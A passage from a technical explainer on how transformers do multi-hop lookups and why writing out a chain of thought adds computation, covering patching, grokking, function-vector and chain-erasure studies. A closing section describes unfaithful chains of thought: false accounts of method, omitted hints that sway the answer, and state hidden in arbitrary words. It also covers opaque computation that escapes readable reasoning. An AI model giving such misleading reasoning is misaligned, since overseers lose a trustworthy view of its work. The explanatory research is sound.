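The model also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. These work alongside the two-step path, so a correct answer alone does not show that a model performed both lookups. Finding a state and finding its capital are different lookups, and one copy of each is enough for this question if the state lookup comes first. The task is harder when the network finds the bridge entity (here, Texas) above the layers that hold the next fact.

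### When the first fact arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six open models from 2023 and 2024. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" question if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately.

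To find out when the bridge entity appeared, they took the vector at the word "Imagine" after each layer and inserted it into a different prompt that made the model describe an entity. If the description named John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present. They found the bridge entity this way for 41% to 78% of the questions, including many that the model answered wrongly. It usually appeared in early layers. Middle layers then carried information about it to the last word of the question, where the final answer appeared.

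If a model fails some questions because the second fact is available only in lower layers, sending the intermediate result back to those layers should help it answer correctly. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. They ran the model on a question and saved the vector from a later layer. Then they ran the model on the same question again, replaced the vector at the same position in an earlier layer with the saved one, and let the pass continue. The network could then apply some of its layers to a result that those layers had helped to produce.

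| Model | Layers | Bridge entity appears: right answers | Bridge entity appears: wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 56–66% |
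| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 62–63% |

The layer numbers are averages. The two figures in the last column come from patching at the end of the first description (the word "Imagine") and at the last word of the question.

The repair rates are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such combinations. Nobody could know in advance which one to use, and some successes may be luck. But luck does not easily explain why the successes at the last word clustered in patches from upper layers to lower ones.

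Lateness explains only some of the failures. The bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, and in one of these the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers, yet this model had the highest repair rate. Timing could matter in another way, because information about the bridge entity generally moved to the last word earlier when the answer was wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, this happened around layer 7 on average, before the bridge entity was readable, so the network may have passed on a result before finishing it.

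Back-patching gives the network more layers in which to finish the calculation, and it also gives the intermediate result access to facts in lower layers. Biran and colleagues considered both explanations, but their experiment can't separate them.

### Storing a fact twice

Experiments on small networks can separate the two explanations, because the researchers decide which facts a network learns and in what form. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer networks on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Everyday equivalents of these facts would be "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data included all 40,000 facts, along with many two-hop combinations such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". These combinations used only 95% of the facts, and the other 2,000 appeared only on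 their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training examples almost perfectly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right, even when the facts in them had appeared in other two-hop examples. With about 50 times as much training, accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. For combinations of the 2,000 other facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

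Wang and colleagues then examined the network's internal vectors, partly by patching. Up to layer 5, the network found the bridge entity, Michelle in the example, and kept the second relation, "born in", for later. The layers above combined the two to find 1964, so they had to hold their own copy of every fact that could come second.

Storing facts twice takes less space than memorising every combination. In one version of the experiment, the training data contained over 310,000 facts and combinations, while two copies of all the facts make only 80,000 items. Training also included a penalty on large weights, which favours compact solutions. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why the network eventually switched from memorising to combining, and they found that it switched sooner with a stronger penalty. The 2,000 other facts never came second in training, so upper copies of them wouldn't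 have helped, and they stayed in the lower layers only.

A similar arrangement in programming is inlining, where a compiler replaces each function call with a copy of the function's code. The compiler makes identical copies automatically, but a transformer has to learn each copy from examples that use it.

A transformer can use the same stored facts twice in one pass without the second copy, as long as neither lookup needs the other's result. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. The lower layers look up both ages at once, at different positions, and the upper layers compare them. The networks learned to compare entities correctly even when their ages had appeared in training only as individual facts.

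When Wang and colleagues made layers share their weights, the network also did better on two-hop combinations of the 2,000 other facts. With shared weights, a fact that the lower layers learn is also available in the higher layers.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks follow the same two-step path on familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking. This conflicts with the view of Wang and colleagues, who thought that networks mostly memorised whole combinations at first. In the paper's account, long training fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. The paper also reports that a network can go through grokking without ending up with the general circuit.

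### What the upper layers fail to learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with a finer division of the test questions. They separated questions by whether each fact had appeared in two-hop training examples or only on its own. They also tested a network whose bottom four layers and top four layers share the same weights, so that it runs one block of four layers twice:

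| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| in two-hop examples | in two-hop examples | perfect after long training | 100% |
| only on its own | in two-hop examples | improves later in training | 97% |
| in two-hop examples | only on its own | near chance | 97% |
| only on its own | only on its own | near chance | 84% |

In the ordinary network, success depends on the second fact. When the network is trained on a single fact such as "Michelle was born in 1964", the lower layers already find 1964, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. This training therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to find the year from an internal vector for Michelle. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the final layer's vector from layer 5's vector with a single matrix. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well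 for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to do a lookup.

They then took a trained network and further trained only layers 5 and above on the 2,000 remaining facts. These layers received the internal vectors for an entity and a relation instead of words. The network did substantially better on the questions it had failed, although this extra training contained no two-hop questions. The problem in these small networks was therefore access to the facts rather than a lack of depth, since the same eight layers were sufficient for other combinations. Better access is also a plausible reason for some of the repairs in Biran and colleagues' models, but those models learned from ordinary text, where researchers cannot control which facts appear together.

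Sharing weights also requires the intermediate result to have the right format, just as a function in a program can take its own output as an argument only if that output has the right type. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vector for a bridge entity at layer 5 and the vector at layer 1 when the same entity appears as a word in the input. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the network with shared weights. An ordinary network can represent the same entity in two unrelated ways at different depths, so a lower layer might not be able to use a result from a higher layer even if it could receive it.

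The repair was less complete in other settings. With facts written in natural language, the network with shared weights answered 79% of questions correctly when only the second fact was missing from two-hop examples, and 66% when both were. In a network designed like Meta's Llama models, the corresponding figures were 74% and 62%.

Ordinary training text may not give a model enough practice with combined facts. Pan and colleagues describe research which found that natural text has too few connections between facts to make a model switch to combining them, so the researchers added artificial combinations. Pan and colleagues also cite a finding that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. A programmer with a function could add a hop by calling it once more.

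### Skipping the bridge

The experiments so far suggest a fixed order, in which the network finds the bridge entity in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They read entities from internal vectors in the same way as Biran and colleagues, and studied questions for which the model got both the full question and each individual fact right.

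For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last word of the starting entity's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the hops one at a time, the final answer would have appeared last.

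Liu and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward steps recall many entities related to the question at once, some of them several hops away. Attention in later layers then selects an answer from these entities. When the researchers interfered with the early recall, the probability of the right answer fell, more so in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

The evidence for reversal is strongest in Llama 3. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appears before the final answer on four-hop questions, at layer 5.4 versus layer 9.5 in the unfiltered averages, although these come from only 42 questions. An answer's early appearance also does not show that the network has finished the computation. A person asked about a Japanese carmaker's home country may think of Japan before working out which company it is, and may still check the answer afterwards.

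Given these results, a correct answer to a long question is weaker evidence that a model looked up facts repeatedly. A model that jumps to a likely answer doesn't need a second copy of a fact, but it fails when the right answer is unusual. Pan and colleagues report that in one study, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions with direct shortcuts. On the remaining questions, correct answers tended to coincide with an internal representation of the bridge entity.

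### Parts that work like functions

Although a transformer cannot send a result back to the same weights, many of its parts resemble functions in other ways. A simple example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer networks without feed-forward steps. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", this head helps to predict "Potter". It depends on another head in the first layer:

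1. In layer 1, a head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Potter" now contains the information that the previous token was "Harry".
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second "Harry" looks for a position whose previous token was "Harry". It finds "Potter" and raises the probability that this token comes next.

Elhage and colleagues gave the network sequences of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times, and the head still found the right positions. It therefore has not just memorised common phrases, but takes any token as its argument, even in combinations that never occur in normal text. The head performs exactly one hop of the k-hop lookup that Sanford and colleagues studied. To continue from "Potter" to another token in the same pass, the network needs another head in a higher layer.

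Heads in different layers can also combine. If one head moves information one position forward and a head in a later layer does the same, together they move it two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head and write it as $h_2 \circ h_1$. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, has about 42 million possible pairs. Most may do nothing useful, and virtual heads contributed little in the small network that Elhage and colleagues examined. A head cannot pair with itself, because the two heads in a pair must be in different layers.

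Larger models can represent an operation separately from its argument. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for "opposite", "small" and the language, and could replace each group independently. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages, and replacing "opposite" with "synonym" produced a synonym of "small". The second replacement required about six times the normal strength, so the parts are not as cleanly interchangeable as those of a program.

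A model can also use the same component for very different tasks. The feature that helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

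### Vectors that select a task

A program can also store a reference to a function and pass it to another part of the program, which runs the function later. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found what they call a rudimentary form of this. They gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and looked for the attention heads that carried information about the task.

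To find these heads, they mixed up the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer tell what the task was. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged the effect over many tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the strongest effect. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is its function vector:

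$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. The set contains the same ten heads for every task, but their outputs differ between tasks.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The tests included only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

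Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers a task, which later layers then carry out. The vector worked best when they added it in early or middle layers, and its effect dropped sharply in late ones. Unlike a reference to a software function, which works wherever the program uses it, a function vector has to be added before the layers that respond to it.

Adding the vectors for simple tasks sometimes produced a vector for a combined task, so function vectors allow some composition. This differs from feeding one function's output into another, because the network receives a single combined instruction at one layer. It must still compute any intermediate results in the layers above.

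Later research found limits to how generally the method works. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors in newer models tend to work only at particular tokens, such as the colon just before the answer. In its tests, adding these vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses the heads differently. It ranks them by how far their output on a task differs from their expected output on general text, without replacing any outputs.

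### Calling from any depth, and returning

Like functions, these parts work on many inputs, take arguments, and produce results that other parts can use. But each part runs only at its own layer, whereas a programmer can call `lookup` at the beginning or end of a program, or inside another call.

They also have no return in the usual sense. No record of a caller determines where a component's result goes, and any later layer may use it, including for purposes unrelated to the original one. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9". Other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses 9 as an intermediate value to reach 27.

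Pan and colleagues partly address this limitation with a change to the architecture called back attention, which lets lower layers use information from higher layers at other positions. It substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions, but a lower layer can't run until the higher layer it draws on has finished, which increases the number of sequential steps.

Duplicate copies also make a model harder to correct. If a country moves its capital, a programmer can change one entry in the table, and every call to `lookup` gives the new answer. In a transformer, changing the fact in the lower layers might fix the answer to "the capital of the country is", but the model could still use the old capital in a two-hop question because a higher layer has its own copy. Wang and colleagues list this difficulty as one drawback of storing the same knowledge more than once.

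## How does writing out steps bring the loop back?

A result that appears in layer 20 cannot return to layer 10 in the same forward pass, but the model can write it out as a token for the next pass to process. If a model writes "Texas" before it answers the question about Dallas, the next pass receives "Texas" as input at layer 1. The lower layers can then look up the capital as they would for a direct question, without a second copy of the fact in the higher layers. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and most current language models can write one before they answer.

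### The forward pass as the body of a loop

Kolaitis and Sengupta define a chain of thought as one function applied again and again. If $F$ maps a text to its next token and $w$ is the question, then

$$F^0(w) = w, \qquad F^i(w) = F^{i-1}(w) \cdot F(F^{i-1}(w))$$

where the dot means that the new token goes at the end of the text. As a program, with a token that ends the process, this is:

```
text = question
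repeat:
    token = forward_pass(text)
    text = text + token
until token == stop
```

The model uses the same weights in every round, so this is a real loop and not an unrolled one, and it runs only as often as the problem requires. A model that uses Euclid's method on 90 and 45 has to write one remainder, 0. For 89 and 55, it has to write nine: 34, 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The five-cup problem shows how the text holds the state of the computation. Take the shuffles P and Q from the AND gate, and write an arrangement as five digits that give the present places of the cups that started at places 1 to 5. Before any shuffle this is 12345. The model writes the running product, which is the combined effect of all the shuffles so far:

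| Pass | Shuffle, read from the question | Last arrangement | Arrangement written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 12345 | 23451 |
| 2 | Q | 23451 | 15243 |
| 3 | undo P | 15243 | 54132 |
| 4 | undo Q | 54132 | 35214 |

The last arrangement differs from 12345, so the shuffles do not cancel. If every arrangement is a single token, each pass needs only one entry from a table of at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations. The table and the number of layers are the same for four shuffles as for four million.

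Attention still has to find the right shuffle in the question. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a method that needs no position encoding. In round $k$, one head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the positions of the loop so far, which yields the number $1/k$. A similar head yields $1/j$ at position $j$ of the question. The network turns each number $x$ into the vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$ and scales it to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so position $k$ of the question gets the highest score.

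The right position can outscore the others by a tiny margin. In round 3, the fourth shuffle scores 0.997, and in round 1,000 the next shuffle trails by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. The proof therefore assumes an idealised form of attention that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or divides it equally if several positions tie.

### How much a chain adds

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can carry out any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, one per gate. Suppose a circuit has inputs $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, a NOT gate that takes $x_1$, and an AND gate that takes $x_2$ and the NOT gate's output. The model first writes 1 for the NOT gate. In the next pass, attention fetches this 1 and the value of $x_2$, the feed-forward step combines them, and the model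 writes 1 for the AND gate. The circuit can have any depth, because each written result enters the next pass at layer 1.

The position encoding holds the program. At each position, it gives the type of the next gate and the indices of the two gates that feed it. The encoding vectors need a length of order $\log n$ to store these indices, but each entry needs only a constant number of bits. One drawback is that each input length has its own circuit, so someone has to supply a new position encoding for each length.

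Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one memory cell at a time and moves between neighbouring cells. Each written token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find out what a memory cell contains, the network does the following:

1. One head adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current location.
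2. Another head looks for the latest token from a step at the same location.
3. The symbol in that token is the content of the cell. If there is no such token, the cell is still blank.

The chain is thus a log of changes from which the network can reconstruct the whole memory. A machine that runs for $t$ steps needs $t$ tokens, plus those for the output. Together with limits on what a chain of a given length can do, this gives the following picture for an input of length $n$:

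| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| order $\log n$ | only problems that need memory of order $\log n$ bits |
| order $n$ | every finite-state machine, including five cups, but nothing that needs more than order $n$ bits of memory |
| any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems in P |

The last row includes the problem of drawing conclusions from rules such as "if A and B, then C", which probably needs far more depth than any practical network has. The row is exact because simulating a chain of $t$ tokens takes about $n^2 + t^2$ operations, so a chain of moderate length can solve only problems in P.

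Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the total length. Their constructions also need the idealised attention and a normalisation step that can act on a selected part of the residual stream. For the Turing machine, attention at each position must also exclude that position. The limits on what chains can do hold without these three conditions.

Very short chains add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps. Li and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about rounding, a chain of order $\log n$ keeps a transformer within TC0. A wide circuit can try every possible version of such a short chain at once and keep the one that the model would really have written. A chain of ten bits has only 1,024 versions, but a chain of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$. For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain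 of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the set of solvable problems.

Writing out steps takes time because hardware has to produce them one by one. With $n^2$ written steps, a transformer can use an ordinary step-by-step search to decide whether a path joins two points. Merrill and Sabharwal's later network for the same problem uses even more filler tokens, but hardware can process those together.

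### Does training find the loop?

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Li and colleagues compared three ways of training networks to compose permutations of five elements. The first gave the network only the final answer as a target. The second also gave it every running product as a target, but did not let it read them back. In the third, the network wrote out the running products as a chain. Only the third worked well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. The second method provided the same information to learn from, so the chain must have helped by adding steps and not just by adding training signals.

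Li and colleagues tested the network somewhat indirectly. They gave it a correct chain and checked whether it predicted every token, instead of letting it write the chain on its own.

Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, trains a one-layer transformer to carry out the loop. In their task, each clause gives the value of one variable in terms of another, and the model writes out the values one at a time. After training, attention at each written value concentrates on that value and the clause that comes next, which are the two inputs that each pass through the loop needs.

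The task determines how far the learned loop extends. If exactly one instruction leads from any given state to any other, a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. But when the model follows a single object through permutations, many permutations make the same move, such as from place 2 to place 4, and their similar clauses draw attention away from the right clause. The model then works only on problems up to a constant multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues proved that further training on the model's own chains overcomes this limit, and each round doubles the length it can handle.

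### How short can a chain be?

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers in which each head attends to a single position. To compute parity, such a transformer needs a chain whose length grows in proportion to the length of the input. Writing the parity so far after each bit is therefore within a constant factor of the shortest possible chain.

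A head that reads only one bit can still decide whether a million bits are all 1, because it only has to look for a 0, and its choice of where to look can depend on the whole input. So the result doesn't follow simply from the fact that every bit matters and each head reads only one.

The proof blocks this route by fixing some of the input bits to values that draw the attention heads to them. Every internal vector then depends on only a small, constant number of the bits that are still free. Fixing these bits as well determines the first written token, then the second, and so on through the chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free when the whole chain, including the answer, is determined. Flipping any one of those bits would change the parity, so a chain this short can't compute it.

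Amiri and colleagues found that a problem solved by a finite-state machine either lies in AC0, in which case the network needs no chain of thought, or requires a chain that grows in proportion to the input. Multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another also require chains at least proportional to the size of the problem.

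These bounds do not apply to ordinary attention, where a single layer can compute parity by averaging. But training rarely produces this solution for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite an explanation based on sensitivity: when any bit can change the answer, the weights must be so precise that a slight deviation breaks the solution. In their experiments with inputs of up to 500 bits, ordinary transformers learned parity when the chain contained every step, every second step or every third step, but not when it skipped more steps.

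### Why dots are not steps

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, also make the text longer, but their content is known in advance, so the network can process them all in a single forward pass. In a 32-layer network, an answer that follows 100 tokens of written-out steps can depend on a computation that runs through 101 passes, or 3,232 layers. If the 100 tokens are dots, the longest path still crosses 32 layers.

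Dots do provide room for intermediate results side by side. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use this room to simulate a circuit, with one filler token for each gate and one for each wire. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit:

1. In the first, every wire token copies the value of the gate where the wire begins.
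2. In the second, every gate token adds up the values of its incoming wires, and the feed-forward step turns the sum into 0 or 1.

Adding filler tokens allows more gates but not a deeper circuit, which requires more layers. The kinds of gates depend on the precision of the numbers. With a fixed number of bits, a running sum stops growing at the largest number the bits can hold, so the network can tell whether any input is 1 but cannot count thousands of 1s. London and Kanade proved that constant-depth transformers with a fixed number of bits and polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows with $\log n$, they solve exactly those in TC0.

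Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that wider vectors, or attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions, don't change the two results, provided that each position has enough bits to store its own number. Using more than logarithmic precision doesn't help either.

Filler tokens can therefore help when a problem has a shallow solution that the network lacks the space to compute. In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer networks with a causal mask learned parity with filler tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them. Amiri and colleagues found that filler dots helped with parity much less than written steps did, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. No polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for the five-cup problem at fixed depth, unless TC0 = NC1.

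### The ceiling of a task

The theorems so far describe what the best possible transformer can do. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what an already trained transformer can still do if it loses its chain. Their answer rests on the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on a task, which they call the task's ceiling. For circuits of depth $d$ with at most $n^s$ gates, the ceiling is

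$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C} \; \Pr_x\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,]$$

where $x$ is a random input, $y(x)$ is the right answer and $C$ ranges over all such circuits, including ones that use random bits. Depth and size have to be fixed first. Otherwise a large enough circuit could simply store every answer for a given input length, and the ceiling would always be 1.

A forward pass is a circuit of this kind, and so is any fixed number of passes in a row. He and colleagues use this to derive three theorems that hold regardless of how the model was trained.

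The first, Necessity, covers the case where someone replaces the chain with text that does not depend on it, such as dots or a repetition of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain then no longer affect the answer. The answer depends only on the replacement and the final pass, which together form a shallow circuit, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

The Depth theorem rules out using a shallow circuit as a shortcut to write the chain itself. If a shallow circuit is used to imitate the model's chains, the distance between the two distributions of chains must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no chain in common. If the model solves every problem and the ceiling is 1/60, the distance is at least 0.983, so the two distributions barely overlap.

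By the Locality theorem, a shallow computation is always enough to get the answer from the finished chain, because the model needs only one more pass to produce the answer. Any work that needs many sequential steps must therefore happen while the model writes the chain.

### What the ceiling for five cups assumes

The main test case is A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five elements. He and colleagues show that a shallow circuit's accuracy on A5 is at most 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, so it does practically no better than guessing. This is stronger than the usual statement that a shallow circuit must fail on some inputs.

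The proof assumes a circuit that does slightly better than guessing on random sequences. It takes a difficult sequence, inserts a random shuffle followed by its reversal between every two neighbouring shuffles, and merges each original shuffle with its new neighbours. With one more random shuffle at each end, the result looks like a completely random sequence, but removing the two outer shuffles from its product gives the original product. Many such randomized versions can run in parallel, and the pattern of the circuit's answers reveals the correct answer. A small advantage on random inputs would thus become a shallow method for every input, which the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 rules out.

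The result has three qualifications. First, the inputs must be uniformly random. If nearly all sequences contained at most three shuffles that change anything, a shallow circuit could pick out those shuffles and multiply them, and the ceiling would be close to 1. Second, He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large input length. Under the ordinary form, the ceiling holds only for infinitely many lengths. Third, the result doesn't specify what length is sufficiently large. At 64 shuffles, an eight-layer network without a chain still reached 88.6% accuracy, far above 1/60, so the ceiling for a network of that depth must take effect at greater lengths.

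A version of the result for parity doesn't depend on a conjecture. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, the highest accuracy it can reach on long random inputs is very close to 1/2.

### Erasing the chain in small networks

He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write the running product after every element, for sequences of 8 to 128 elements. On the group A5, accuracy was 100% at every length. When they replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks also trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer, fell from 71–80% to the same level.

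This agrees with the Necessity theorem but is weak evidence for it, because accuracy also dropped to the level of guessing on tasks with a ceiling of 1. The networks had learned only to read the answer from the chain, whether or not another method existed.

Networks trained without a chain are a better test. He and colleagues gave them the running product as a target at every position, to make learning as easy as possible. With four layers and 128 elements, the results were:

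| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| even shuffles of four cups, with a counter modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| all shuffles of five cups | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| even shuffles of five cups (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

In the third row, the ceiling is twice the guessing rate because a network can find the parity of the result by counting. In the second row, a perfect shallow solution exists, but training found only the part that depends on counts, and the model guessed among the four remaining possibilities. A model's accuracy can therefore fall short of 100% because its depth allows no perfect solution or because training failed to find one.

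As expected, deeper networks kept the running product correct for more elements. On A5, a two-layer network was correct for about the first 8 elements, a four-layer network for about 30, and an eight-layer network for about 110.

He and colleagues also shortened the chain to only every second, fourth or eighth product, and so on. On A5, only the full chain worked. They take this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with every second product also grows with the input, and four layers can easily compute two compositions per pass. Training therefore better explains why the half-length chain failed. It is still not known how short a chain can be for A5, but He and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers need a length of order at least $n/\log n$.

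### Erasing the chain in language models

The same researchers gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the A5 problem in words. The prompt described rotations of an object and listed how each one changed every orientation. With chains of thought of at most 2,048 tokens, the largest model named the correct final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

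The ceiling can't explain this, because a few layers are enough to compose four rotations. The models' accuracy also fell to chance on the two groups with a ceiling of 1, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss. The models worked through all the groups step by step instead of using the available shortcuts.

The researchers then tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. After each model wrote its chain of thought, they replaced it and made the model state its answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the AIME, a harder contest for American school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on those from 2025.

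Nobody knows how well a transformer could do on these benchmarks without a chain. The losses show how heavily these models rely on the steps they write, but not that every transformer would need a chain for the same problems. A model trained to answer immediately might do better than these models do when their reasoning is replaced with dots.

Keeping only the beginning of the chain gave a more detailed picture. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy closely followed how often the remaining text already contained the right answer:

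| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Right answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Shuffling the sentences in a completed chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. At that point, the model only had to find the sentence with the answer, so the result doesn't mean that it could have written the sentences in any order.

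Scrambling the individual tokens did as much harm as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But their appendix describes two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly when the chain is intact. One picks the most frequent token in the chain, so scrambling doesn't affect it. The other checks the order first and guesses if it is wrong. A drop after scrambling can therefore come from the way a model reads its chain, even when the answer is easy to recover.

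### Necessary but not always faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. None of the three theorems requires this, because they concern only whether the answer depends on the content of the chain, and any content that carries the intermediate state is enough. A model could write "Tuesday" for the arrangement 23451 and "apple" for 15243, as long as later passes decode the words accordingly. He and colleagues point out that the proofs would also work if each pass gave the next a list of numbers instead of a word.

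Even a readable chain can mix results the model needs with a false explanation of how it got them, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave of its addition. For example, a model adding a long list of numbers might write the correct running total after each step, next to a false description of its method. It would need the totals to reach the right answer, but the description would still be wrong. The theorems also allow omissions, because a model need not write down anything it can work out in a single pass. If a prejudice or a hint in the question tips the final decision, the model may be able to apply it in one pass and never mention it in the chain.

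A chain is easier to check than to write if every step follows from the previous ones by a shallow computation. For the cups, a checker can test all the steps at the same time, checking whether each shuffle turns the previous arrangement into the next, and accept the chain if every step passes. A single forward pass can do this even when no single pass could have found the final arrangement. If the chain skips a long stretch of steps, the checker has to redo the missing work, and if the chain contains only the final arrangement, the checker has to solve the original problem.

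## How much step-by-step work can current models do before they write anything?

A fixed number of layers can do a lot of computation, and the models that He and colleagues tested still solved some competition problems without their chains of thought. Researchers estimate how much a model can do before it writes anything by counting the steps its design allows and by measuring how hard a problem it can answer immediately.

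### Counting the steps in one pass

The number of layers is a rough measure, because a layer does more work in some models than in others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind count elementary operations instead. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do between two readable points. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so this is the depth of one forward pass. Writing 1,000 tokens makes the whole computation a thousand times longer but leaves its opaque serial depth almost unchanged.

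For a network that computes a function $f$ and has $S$ parameters, the definition is

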